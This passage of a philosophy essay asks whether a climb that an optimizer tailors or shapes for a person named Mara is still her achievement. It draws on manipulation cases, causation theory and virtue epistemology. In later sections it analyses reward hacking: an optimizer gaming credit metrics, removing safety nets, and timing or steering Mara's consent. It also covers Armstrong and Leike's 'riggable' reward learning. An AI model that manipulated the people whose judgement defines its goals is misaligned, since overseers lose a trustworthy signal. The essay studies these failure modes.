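These views are harder to defend when a plan goes wrong. De Marco and Cyr describe a gentle woman, Sally. A team of psychologists replaces her values overnight so that she will murder one neighbour, but the team makes a mistake and she murders another. Only Sally intended that murder, so Waller's principle doesn't reduce her blame for it. Yet anyone who excuses Sally when the plan works will presumably excuse her here too. De Marco and Cyr also object that the principle reduces a man's blame for eating a chocolate bar if a friend suggested it. By the same reasoning, Mara would lose some credit whenever a friend proposed the climb.

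Schlosser (2015), in *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument*, looks for the difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one in how the zygote's creation relates to the circumstances that later shape the person. Diana designed Ernie to react to his particular circumstances by doing A, whereas an ordinary zygote isn't matched to its future in this way. Tailoring reverses Diana's method, because the optimizer fits the circumstances to a person who already exists and whose character it didn't choose. A reader who thinks that Diana's design spoils Ernie's act could therefore still accept a tailored climb.

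The remaining diagnosis is a very general kind of bad luck. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, points out that the two premises show at most that freedom and determinism can't occur together, not that determinism is what takes freedom away. Ernie's problem might instead be "constitutive luck". He didn't create himself, so he isn't the ultimate source of what he does. Mickelson only sketches this explanation. If it is right, nobody is free in any universe, because nobody creates herself. An unplanned climb would then be no more Mara's own than one the optimizer tailored for her.

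### Changing someone in mid-life

Unlike Ernie, Sally had a character before psychologists overwrote it, and most people find her case much clearer. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, checks the wish against her new values, finds no objection and carries it out. Mele compares her with Chuck, a murderer with the same values who deliberately made himself cruel. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally isn't, even though they act from similar motives.

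The usual explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling her own mind, so she had no opportunity to examine the new values before they took effect. This explanation applies even when nobody planned the change. De Marco and Cyr imagine a woman, Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm, and many people would excuse her as well. The explanation doesn't apply to Ernie, because Diana had finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

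Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, gives an example closer to Mara's. Beth is a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor fails to persuade her to study all the time, so he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies and less about everything else. She is surprised to find she would rather study than go camping, but she weighs the reasons and stays home to work. If Beth then comes top of her class, she will have done all the studying, but the professor will have decided what she cared about.

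An optimizer that rewired Mara overnight to love heights would do what Beth's professor did. Years of well-chosen books and remarks are different, because Mara can argue with what she reads and hears. On a bypassing view, this slower influence might leave her climb entirely her own.

Gideon Yaffe's work, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, suggests a reason to worry about slow shaping too. He compares two men who grow up in a dark room, one raised there by a captor who wants him docile and the other there by misfortune. If the second man starts to develop differently, nothing pushes him back. The captor would correct any such change in the first man, who therefore has fewer possible lives open to him. An optimizer that sent Mara another book whenever her interest in mountains faded would limit her in the same way.

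Having the optimizer withdraw before the climb wouldn't help much, because it exercises its control through planning. De Marco and Cyr point out that a manipulator who planned well enough could die immediately after the first intervention, and the victim would seem no freer.

Sudden changes of character that people neither foresee nor control also happen in ordinary life, as some new parents and religious converts report. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, explain how compatibilists use these changes to argue that people like Sally are responsible. In Michael McKenna's version, Sally is as responsible for her acts as anyone else but isn't responsible for her character, so she is responsible for fewer things. Applied to shaping, this would give Mara full credit for the climb but none for being brave enough to attempt it. Someone whose parents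 taught her to be brave might be in the same position.

### Mackie and Plantinga

The older form of the question concerned God. In "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955), the philosopher J. L. Mackie objected to the common view that God had to allow evil in order to give people freedom. He argued that if a person can freely choose well once, it is possible for her to freely choose well every time. God could therefore have made people who always freely do right, rather than harmless automata or free people who sometimes do wrong. Mackie thought that a good and all-powerful being would have done so.

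Alvin Plantinga's reply, in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), depends on distinguishing two ways of bringing something about. Plantinga thinks an act is free only if nothing causes the person to do it, so not even God can cause someone to act freely. But God can create circumstances in which he knows the person will freely do the right thing, which Plantinga calls "weakly actualizing" the result. God can't bring about every result this way, because he doesn't decide what the person would freely do in those circumstances. If Mara would freely turn back in clear weather, God can't create clear weather and also have her freely go on. Plantinga argues that, for all anyone knows, every person would go wrong at least once in any world God could have created. If so, God couldn't have created the world Mackie describes.

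Tailoring is weak actualization by a less well-informed agent. Anyone who accepts Plantinga's reply already believes that an agent can choose a person's circumstances because of what she will do in them and still leave her completely free. Otherwise God's foresight in creating the world would have taken away everyone's freedom. Mackie would presumably have had even less reason to object, since he saw no contradiction in God making people who always freely choose well.

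Plantinga's limit also applies to the optimizer, but it may not restrict the optimizer much. Suppose we replace the eleven attempts considered earlier with eleven possible settings for a single attempt. Mara has an independent 0.30 chance of success in each setting, and there is already a fact about whether she would succeed there. An optimizer that knew those facts would have a 0.98 chance of finding a setting in which she succeeds, and she would need only one attempt. It would not have to change her character or help her on the rock.

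This assumes that the settings are independent, but if Mara would lose her nerve on one ridge, she would probably lose it on another. It also assumes that there are facts about what people would freely do in situations that never arise, which critics of Plantinga doubt. Without such facts, the optimizer could only pick the setting with the best odds, which is all an agent working with probabilities tries to do anyway.

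### What people judge in experiments

These arguments depend heavily on reactions to strange stories, and several researchers have tested whether people outside philosophy share those reactions. Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* reports three online studies. A pilot with 391 people used a story in which a scientist raises a boy called Bill from infancy so that he will want to kill a woman called Mrs White. Bill grows up educated and clear-headed, and kills her. In the morally good version, the scientist wants Bill to save her, and Bill does. The comparison cases leave out the scientist's successful interference.

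The next two studies used versions of the zygote case in which a goddess creates Bill. In Study 1, with 532 people, Bill either kills his aunt for her money or uses an inheritance from her to found a homeless shelter. In the comparison case, the goddess has nothing to do with his birth. Study 2, with 1,111 people, used a milder act. Bill finds $500 in a wallet and either keeps it or returns it. At first Cova found no significant difference between the versions, so he recruited more participants and gave 255 of them a story with no goddess. The table shows average ratings of Bill's responsibility, combined from several questions, on a scale from −3 to 3.

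| Bill's act | Someone else planned it | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Kills Mrs White | 1.29 | 2.61 |
| Saves Mrs White | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.73 |
| Founds a homeless shelter | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| Keeps the wallet | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Returns the wallet | 1.82 | 1.87 |

The averages are all above the midpoint, so participants generally thought Bill was responsible whether or not someone had planned his act. Planning significantly reduced the ratings for the three bad acts but not for any of the good ones. Participants answered one direct question about whether Bill deserved credit for his good deed. For the shelter, the average was 2.06 when the goddess had designed him and 2.14 when she hadn't. For the wallet, it was 1.83 when she had designed him and 1.68 in the version without her.

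Cova's explanation is that people hold someone responsible for acts that come from his real values, or "deep self". They more readily believe that a person is good deep down than that he is thoroughly bad, so they still attribute a good deed to him after learning that someone else planned it. If this is right, a person who helps strangers may still get credit because people assume that she was kind all along. People have no similar reason to assume that a climber was strong and skilful all along.

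The same participants thought Bill less free when the goddess had designed him, even when he did something good. Ratings of his free will fell from 2.27 to 1.34 for the shelter and from 2.42 to 1.74 for the wallet. So they gave him full credit for acts they considered less free. Whether this supports tailoring depends on whether authorship is closer to deserving credit or to being free.

Mara's optimizer can't predict perfectly, but this probably matters little. De Marco and Cyr's survey reports an argument by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias that even a being in a deterministic world couldn't predict everything its creatures would do. In Cova's Study 1, however, the reduction in Bill's responsibility didn't differ significantly between a goddess who was 95% confident that he would commit the murder and one who was certain. Perfect foresight alone didn't lower his responsibility in Study 2. When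 the goddess knew exactly what Bill would do but had no part in creating him, his responsibility ratings were about the same as when she could only guess.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments to find out which part of manipulation reduces responsibility. At least the first five each had 480 participants, recruited online. Participants read about a first cause that leads a second one to bring about a death. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill, and he knocks a table into Cedric, who dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded.

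The later experiments added the elements of manipulation one at a time. It made no significant difference to the second party's rated responsibility whether the first party was human, acted intentionally or foresaw what the second would do. Intentions about the result had more effect. The figures below are average responsibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a second person who intends the death.

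| Difference between the two versions | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation instead of a non-human cause | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| The first person intends the second person's act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The first person also intends the death, and alters the environment to cause it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The first person bypasses the second person's mind instead of altering the environment | 5.42 | 3.63 |

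Altering the environment corresponds roughly to tailoring, and bypassing to the more drastic kinds of shaping. Bypassing lowered the rating by about 1.8 points, three times as much as altering the environment with the intent to cause the death. Even the smaller drop calls for some caution, because the 4.87 in the third row and the 5.42 in the fourth come from the same kind of case with different participants. Two groups who read equivalent stories may therefore differ by about half a point.

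Murray and Lombrozo also describe an earlier finding by Phillips and Shaw (2015) that people blamed workers less for attacking a village when their government had deliberately manipulated them into it than when its influence was unintentional. This supports the view that intentions matter to people's judgements, at least for blame.

Mele doubts that untrained people's opinions about such complicated matters are worth much. He would rather ask people who have thought hard about responsibility and remain undecided. Cova answers that responsibility is an everyday notion that philosophers took from ordinary practice. The notion of achieving something oneself is at least as ordinary, and Mara presumably wants a climb that she and other climbers would recognize as hers.

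### Credit for an achievement

Nearly all this evidence concerns moral responsibility, which can differ from credit for an achievement. A burglar who opens a very difficult safe has achieved something and deserves blame for it, while someone who returns a lost wallet deserves praise but hasn't achieved much. People judging an achievement consider whether the person chose it, but also how hard the task was and how far the person's skill and effort explain the result.

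This difference could make shaping look less harmful than the experiments suggest. Parents who start a three-year-old on the violin and organize her childhood around it have decided what she will want. If she becomes a great violinist, few people deny that her playing is her own achievement, though they may pity her or disapprove of her parents. Her skill depends on thousands of hours of her own practice, whoever first gave her the wish to play. Moral credit seems more sensitive to where a wish came from. De Marco and Cyr suggest that if manipulators made Chuck kind overnight, many people would give him no credit for his later charitable acts.

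Tailoring can make an achievement smaller by making it easier. The responsibility studies couldn't detect this, since giving money to a shelter isn't difficult in the way a climb is. If the optimizer finds Mara the one week of perfect weather in ten years, her climb is easier and therefore a smaller achievement. It would be equally small if she had picked that week by luck, so the loss comes from the good weather and not from the planning. The optimizer could avoid much of the loss by choosing a setting that suits Mara's particular strengths but is still hard for most climbers.

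Some video games secretly tailor their difficulty in a similar way. *Resident Evil 4* (2005), for example, makes its enemies less aggressive when a player is doing badly. An experiment using such a game would be more relevant than one about a murder. Some players would win after the game had secretly become easier because they were struggling. Others would win a game that had been equally easy from the start, for reasons unrelated to them. The researcher would then tell both groups what had happened and ask how much credit they deserved for winning. If the first group gave themselves less credit, something besides the lower difficulty would explain it. They might mind the planning itself, or they might mind only that the help came after they began to fail, which would make it more like a backstop than tailoring.

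People also don't seem to divide responsibility into fixed shares. When the first person in Murray and Lombrozo's last experiment deliberately altered the environment to cause a death, participants rated that person's responsibility at 5.90 out of 7 and the second person's at 5.42. Credit for success often works the same way. People can admire a coach for planning an athlete's season brilliantly without admiring the athlete any less.

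Some of the discomfort about a tailored climb may concern the optimizer's relationship with Mara more than her authorship. The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a universe knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames him for it. Todd thinks God has no right to blame him, and takes this as evidence that Ernie isn't to blame. Matt King replies that Ernie's innocence would make everyone's blame equally wrong, so it can't explain why God's blame seems wrong in a special way. The same may be true of praise. If the optimizer congratulated Mara on the summit after secretly choosing her week, her route and her partner, she might well find it insulting, even though her partner could rightly congratulate her on the same climb.

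## Whether tests of the person's contribution can exclude rigging

People disagree about whether a planned climb is Mara's own, but few would credit her with a climb in which her effort made no difference. A designer could therefore test what Mara contributed instead of trying to define authorship in general. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several such tests, but they did not design them for an optimizer that would search for the surest way to pass.

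### Whether the summit depends on her effort

The simplest test is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. A result depends on an act in this sense if it would not have occurred without the act. Mara passes if she reaches the summit with a full effort and would not have reached it with a half-hearted one.

The optimizer needs a probability for this. On some possible days, Mara would reach the summit however hard she tried. On other days she would reach it only with a full effort, and on the rest she would fail regardless. Assume that effort never prevents success, so there are no days on which only slacking would get her up. P(summit given slack) is then the share of days on which she succeeds regardless. P(summit given effort) is that share plus the share of days on which effort decides the result, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the days on which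 effort matters. If nothing influences both how hard she tries and what kind of day it is, the probability that she passes is:

Dependence score = P(effort) × [P(summit given effort) − P(summit given slack)].

Suppose a half-hearted attempt normally has a 0.05 chance of success, because Mara's partners sometimes haul a tired climber up the hard parts. The settings from the objection about staged success then score as follows.

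| Setting | P(effort) | P(summit given effort) | P(summit given slack) | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Backstopped | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Tailored and shaped | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The hidden drone no longer helps the optimizer, because it would get Mara to the top whether or not she tried. Delivery scores 0 for the same reason. But the tailored and shaped setting still scores far higher than the ordinary one, because Mara's effort decides whether she succeeds in it.

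The formula also gives the optimizer a reason to remove safety nets. If it replaced Mara's partners with people who would never haul her up, P(summit given slack) would fall from 0.05 to 0 and the tailored score would rise to 0.98. Removing help that only gets her down to the valley wouldn't raise the score, because that help doesn't put her on the summit. In practice, the two kinds of help are hard to separate, because a partner who is strong and kind enough to get an injured climber off a ledge is also likely to pull a tired one up the last pitch.

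The optimizer could bring back the drone and program it to help only if Mara made a full effort and failed. If she slacked, her probability of success would be just 0.05, so the score would be 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.05), or about 0.56, which is twice the ordinary score. The drone would do some of the climbing in almost half of her successes. In those cases, reaching the summit would still depend on her effort, but as a condition for getting the drone's help.

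The formula also depends on the assumption that effort and success have no common cause. Suppose half of all days are fine and half are stormy, and Mara tries only on fine days. Her chance of success is 0.9 on fine days and 0.1 on stormy days, however hard she tries. Her recorded success rate would then be 0.9 with effort and 0.1 without it, and the formula would give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although her effort made no difference on any day. An optimizer that took its figures from such records could raise its score by encouraging her whenever she was going to succeed anyway. To avoid this, the designer has to compare effort with slacking on the same day, which requires a causal model.

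### The intervener who never acts

A score of 0 for the backstopped setting also seems too harsh. On half of the days when Mara makes a full effort, she climbs every pitch herself and the drone never leaves the ground. It is odd to give her no credit because an unused drone was waiting behind a ridge.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a well-known argument of this kind in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he can tell what Jones will decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to do it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference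 with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided the action, yet Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did. (Nozick had independently used a similar example in lectures some years earlier.) The same reasoning would give Mara full credit on the days when the drone stays put. It also counts against the requirement, suggested by the comparison between fasting and starving, that she have had real alternatives. If the optimizer had closed every way down but she never thought of turning back, the closed paths would have played no part in her climb.

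A common reply is that Jones did have an alternative, though a thin one. Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes this as the "flicker of freedom" response, on which Jones could have avoided giving the sign that he was going to decide as he did. Mara's alternative is more substantial. She will end up on the summit whatever she does, but whether she climbs the last pitch or is carried up it by a drone is up to her. A designer could therefore test whether "Mara climbed every pitch" depends on her effort, instead of whether "Mara is on the summit" does. An idle drone would then not count against her, but the designer would need a separate test for whether a pitch counts as one that Mara climbed.

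### Actual causation

Computer scientists have a formal way to ignore help that is never used. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, defines "actual causation", the relation between a particular event and what it brought about, as opposed to a general law such as "smoking causes cancer". In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's, and the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw wasn't the cause.

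The definition describes the world with variables, and with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. It exists in three versions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still prefers as the easiest to work with. An event is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

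- The event and the result both happened.
- There is some set of other variables such that, if the event had been different and those variables had kept their actual values, the result would not have happened.
- The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

The middle condition is the main test. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it, the bottle would have stayed whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause.

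For Mara, take a day when a full effort is enough to get her up. Let E be 1 if she makes a full effort, C be 1 if she climbs the last pitch, D be 1 if the drone hauls her up it, and S be 1 if she reaches the summit. The equations are:

C = E

D = 1 − C

S = 1 if C = 1 or D = 1, and 0 otherwise.

In the actual case, E, C and S are 1 and D is 0. Changing E to 0 makes C = 0 and D = 1, so S is still 1 and the but-for test fails. But if we hold D at its actual value of 0 and change E to 0, then S = 0. Mara's effort is therefore an actual cause of her success. The drone's readiness isn't, because removing the drone would change nothing while she was climbing the pitch herself.

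An objective could reward the probability that her effort is an actual cause of her reaching the summit. The table compares this objective with the dependence score and adds the case of the drone that helps only those who try.

| Setting | Dependence score | P(effort is an actual cause of the summit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Backstopped | 0 | 0.30 |
| Backstopped, but only after a full effort | 0.56 | 0.59 |
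| Tailored and shaped | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Actual causation is a clear improvement in one respect. Ordinary backstops and partners who would have hauled Mara if she had slacked now don't affect the score, so the optimizer has no reason to get rid of them.

The drone that rewards effort still passes. When Mara tries hard and fails, the drone comes because she tried, and she would not have reached the summit otherwise. Her effort is therefore a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause of this simple kind is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. Because the definition places no limit on how a cause makes a difference to the result, telephoning for a helicopter is also an actual cause of arriving on the summit.

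Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an event's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the result would depend on the event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each of the winner's voters. Suzy's is 1/2, because one change, Billy not throwing, would make the bottle's breaking depend on her throw.

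By this measure, one idle drone reduces Mara's responsibility to 1/2, and a second independent drone reduces it to 1/3. An optimizer that maximized her expected responsibility would again have a reason to remove safety nets. The measure also doesn't penalize tailoring, since a climber with no backup is fully responsible for getting up a route even if it was carefully chosen to suit her. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think are needed to answer moral questions.

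All these verdicts depend on the model, as Halpern and Pearl emphasize. If the model of the rock-throwing has no variables for whose rock hit the bottle, their original definition counts Billy's throw as a cause too. Suzy's score of 1/2 also depends on the modeller's choices. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so holding that fixed requires no change from what happened, and Suzy would get full responsibility. To get 1/2, the modeller has to rule out as unreasonable any case in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

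*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgements of actual causation are subjective, because they depend on the choice of model. This is tolerable when people can argue about the model, but dangerous in an optimizer's objective. If the optimizer builds the model itself, it can leave out the variable for who got Mara up the last pitch, and her effort may then count as a cause even on days when the drone did the work. To prevent this, a designer would have to fix the variables in advance for every form of help the optimizer might invent.

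### Success that comes from skill

The case of the drone that waits for Mara to fail shows that her effort has to produce the result in the right way. Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar problem, because someone can have good reasons for a belief that is true by luck.

Ernest Sosa compares believing to archery. He calls a performance accurate if it reaches its goal, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it reaches its goal because it is competent (von Kriegstein 2019, *Succeeding Competently*). If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Mara's climb isn't apt either if a drone hauls her up the last pitch, even if the drone came because she had tried so hard. If the drone stays on the ground, her climb is apt. These verdicts match most people's judgements better than those of either causal test.

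But Sosa's account of competence leaves room for the other kinds of rigging. He divides full competence into the underlying skill (the "seat"), the person's present condition, such as being awake and sober (the "shape"), and the surroundings, which must be generally favourable (the "situation"). Being unable to shoot in a hurricane doesn't count against an archer. An optimizer can supply all three parts. It can build Mara's skill through years of shaping, make sure she sleeps well the night before, and tailor the situation. When she climbs, her success will manifest her competence, so the climb will be apt.

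An example in the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012) excludes one extreme form of tailoring. A man called Temp forms beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a broken thermometer, whose readings fluctuate at random. Whenever Temp looks, a hidden helper who controls the heating makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, and not by luck, but Pritchard denies that they are knowledge. In his view they have the wrong "direction of fit", because the room follows Temp's beliefs when his beliefs should follow the room.

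An optimizer could help Mara in the same way by pushing a hold out of the rock wherever she reached. She could hardly fail, but her success would not come from any ability to read rock. The optimizer could also help her without changing the rock. If she picked her holds by guesswork and the optimizer predicted every guess, it could search the world for a route on which they all happened to be right. Mara would make every move herself on natural rock, but the route would have been chosen to fit her guesses. A test of competence excludes this, because the same guesses would fail on most similar routes.

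The test doesn't exclude a route that suits Mara's strengths. If she is better at climbing cracks than smooth slabs, and the optimizer finds her a mountain full of cracks, she still has to read each one correctly. Her beliefs therefore depend on what the rock is like, as Temp's should have depended on the temperature of the room.

A stricter test would require Mara's ability to be the main explanation of her success. Pritchard distinguishes this strong requirement from a weak one, which requires only that the success be a product of ability. The strong version might count against tailoring, since the optimizer's planning explains much of her success. But what counts as the main explanation depends on who is asking. Mara's partner would mention her footwork, while an engineer who built the optimizer would mention its choice of route. Von Kriegstein objects to a similar account by the philosopher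 John Greco, arguing that whether Charlemagne's conquest of Saxony was an achievement can't depend on the context in which people discuss it.

A test that excludes luck does not exclude rigging either. Pritchard thinks knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. The equivalent condition for climbing is that Mara could not easily have failed. The tailored climb, with a 0.99 chance of success, meets this condition much better than an ordinary climb with a 0.5 chance.

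### Knowing what one is doing

Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement requires knowledge of the process. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Competence consists largely in having justified true beliefs about how one's actions lead to the result. As von Kriegstein describes the details, beliefs that cover more of the causal chain carry more weight, and a person's degree of competence is the weight of the justified true beliefs she has divided by the weight of all those she could have. If the truths about climbing the mountain had a total weight of 10, and Mara knew truths with a total weight of 8, her competence would be 0.8.

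This requirement counts against hidden help that Mara actually uses. Many of her beliefs about how she is climbing are false if she is pulling on disguised handholds, or if she thinks her own strength is lifting her when a fine wire is taking half her weight.

Von Kriegstein objects, however, that many truths about an activity have nothing to do with doing it well. Bradford's own example is Rudy, a good driver who thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Learning how the engine works would make him a better mechanic but not a better driver. An optimizer that maximized the fraction could likewise raise Mara's score by lecturing her on the chemistry of rope, even if this didn't improve her climbing.

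The requirement also doesn't exclude tailoring. It concerns the causal chain from Mara's actions to the summit, and the optimizer chose her week, route and partner before that chain began. The idle drone isn't part of the chain either. Bradford says that a success can be an achievement even in very serendipitous circumstances. If Mara's climb can be an achievement when she gets a perfect week by chance, it doesn't require her to know how the week was chosen.

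Von Kriegstein's own test is better suited to hidden plans. In outline, a person succeeds competently if her actions make success likely and she justifiably sees her plan as a good one. There must also be no unforeseen event that would have undermined that justification if she had known about it, unless some further event would have restored it. His example is Felix, who wants to be a millionaire by 24 and starts an online dating site. The site is doing well when the army seizes power and shuts down the internet, as it has secretly planned for years. The generals then compensate successful online businesses, also as planned, and the payment makes Felix a millionaire. Success was likely all along, and Felix's work led to it, but he had no idea how it would come about. Von Kriegstein's diagnosis is that Felix should have changed his plan if he had foreseen the coup.

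The final exception seems to make the test admit Felix's case again. The generals' payment is a further event, and if he had known about both the coup and the payment, he could reasonably have kept to his plan. An optimizer could exploit the same gap. Suppose a rockfall is going to block Mara's gully and the optimizer secretly clears it the night before. Knowing only about the rockfall would have given her reason to abandon her plan, but if she had also known about the clearing, she could reasonably have kept to it.

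A climb tailored to Mara would pass the test even with that gap closed. If she learned that the optimizer had chosen her route because she was likely to complete it, she would have more reason to think her plan was good.

Mara might still object. Von Kriegstein points out that people often build parts of the process into their goals, as when a mountaineer wants to reach the summit in a certain way. To find out exactly what a person's goal is, he suggests describing possible successes to her and asking which she would recognize as reaching it. Mara might say that a climb somebody else arranged wasn't what she had in mind.

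### Whether she would accept the process

A test of endorsement lets Mara decide whether her success is her own. The philosopher John Christman developed such a test for desires. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on the process without distorted judgement or self-deception. Applied to climbs, the test would count Mara's success as her own if she would accept how it came about once she knew.

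This is the first test that can exclude tailoring, because Mara may refuse to accept the tailoring. The test also adapts to what she cares about. A climber who cares only about the moves on the rock can accept an optimizer that picks the weather for her climb, while one who wants to have found her own way up can reject it.

The requirement of undistorted reflection matters most for shaping. If the optimizer rewired Mara to love heights, it could also rewire her to approve of the rewiring, and she would sincerely accept the whole process. Christman's test excludes this case as long as the designer can say which influences distort reflection. The optimizer's years of well-chosen books are harder to judge, since people also learn to reflect by reading.

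In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz thinks an autonomous life requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people. Coercion reduces a person's options, while manipulation, which can leave her options unchanged, distorts how she makes decisions or forms her goals. Under the independence condition, secretly rewiring Mara would disqualify her climb even if she approved of it afterwards. Frightening her away from sailing with invented shipwrecks so that she took up climbing would also disqualify it.

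Whether tailoring violates Raz's condition depends on how the optimizer gets Mara to the chosen week and route. If it lies about the other weeks, it manipulates her. If it tells her truthfully that Tuesday will be clear, it seems only to give her a good reason. Many cases fall between these, where the optimizer tells her selective truths. It might mention Tuesday's sunshine and the charm of one possible partner but never bring up the alternatives. A designer would have to draw a line somewhere among these cases, and the optimizer would look for whatever worked best on the permitted side.

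### When the optimizer can influence the answer

Including endorsement in an objective has a further weakness, because the optimizer can influence Mara's verdict. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn what to maximize while already trying to maximize it.

They describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", while becoming a doctor, which is harder, earns only 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, and so chooses the answer while appearing to learn it. The child will still ask her even if doing so loses 1 point whichever career is right,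 because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money for bankers and a stethoscope for doctors. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that asked neither of them kept half its weight on each career. The agent learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the money, which was worth 4.9 points by its own scoring but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

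Mara's optimizer could behave similarly. Suppose a tailored climb counts only if she accepts the tailoring. If the optimizer asks her beforehand, she has a 0.3 chance of accepting, and if she refuses, it must leave the setting as it is. Asking first is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.30, or about 0.50. If the optimizer instead tailors the climb in secret and asks her on the summit, when she is happy, she has a 0.9 chance of accepting. That is worth 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, so the optimizer will wait until the summit to ask. If the rules counted silence as consent, it might never ask.

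Keeping Mara's average verdict fixed would not be enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess for a side chosen by coin toss and is supposed to want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it will want its own side to lose. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is "unriggable" in their sense. The agent swaps the rewards anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An optimizer might similarly leave Mara accepting half of all possible processes, but make sure they include the one it is about to use.

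They therefore recommend that the learning process be "uninfluenceable", meaning that facts about the environment settle the right answer and the agent's actions can only reveal it. One way to achieve this is to define the reward by a counterfactual. Suppose an agent maximizes whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. It can then write the reward itself. If it instead maximizes what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because its own message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

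For Mara, the test would be whether she would have accepted the process if the optimizer had never influenced her. This protects her verdict from everything the optimizer does, including years of shaping, but it also fixes the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If Mara changed her mind after ten years of living alongside the optimizer, her new view would not count, even if she had good reasons for it. The test would instead use the judgment of a hypothetical Mara who had never met an optimizer and might have no settled opinion about them.

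Making the verdict impossible to influence also doesn't limit what the optimizer does after receiving it. If that other Mara would have been happy to let someone choose her week, the optimizer can tailor it to any extent.

### Telling Mara everything

A designer could try to avoid these hypothetical verdicts by requiring the optimizer to tell Mara, before she set out, everything it had arranged and why, and to get her agreement. This disclosure rule makes staging very difficult, because she can't mistake an easy peak for the hard one after hearing about the swapped signs. A secret backstop becomes an ordinary safety measure that she can refuse. If she learns that the drone will haul her up as a reward for trying, she can tell the optimizer not to send it.

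Disclosure alone doesn't ensure that Mara understands. The optimizer could satisfy the rule with ten thousand pages of accurate detail about barometric pressure. A knowledge requirement like Bradford's would help if the designer extended it to cover the planning. Mara would have to know why she was on this route this week and how likely she would have been to succeed elsewhere. She could then compare the tailored climb with the one she would have attempted on her own.

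The optimizer may still prefer tailoring even if it must tell Mara about it. Suppose, as before, that learning that she is very unlikely to fail reduces her probability of making a full effort from 0.99 to 0.7. The dependence score of the tailored setting then falls from 0.93 to 0.7 × (0.99 − 0.05), or about 0.66, which is still well above the ordinary setting's 0.27. So the optimizer will openly tailor Mara's climb if she is likely enough to agree.

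An openly tailored climb can pass every test at once. Mara's effort determines whether she reaches the summit, and it is an actual cause of her getting there. Her skill explains each move. She knows how the climb came about and accepts it, and she might have accepted it even if she had never met the optimizer. Someone who hires a mountain guide and asks him to pick the best week is in the same position, and few people would deny that the client climbed the mountain. Open tailoring may pass the tests because there is nothing wrong with it.

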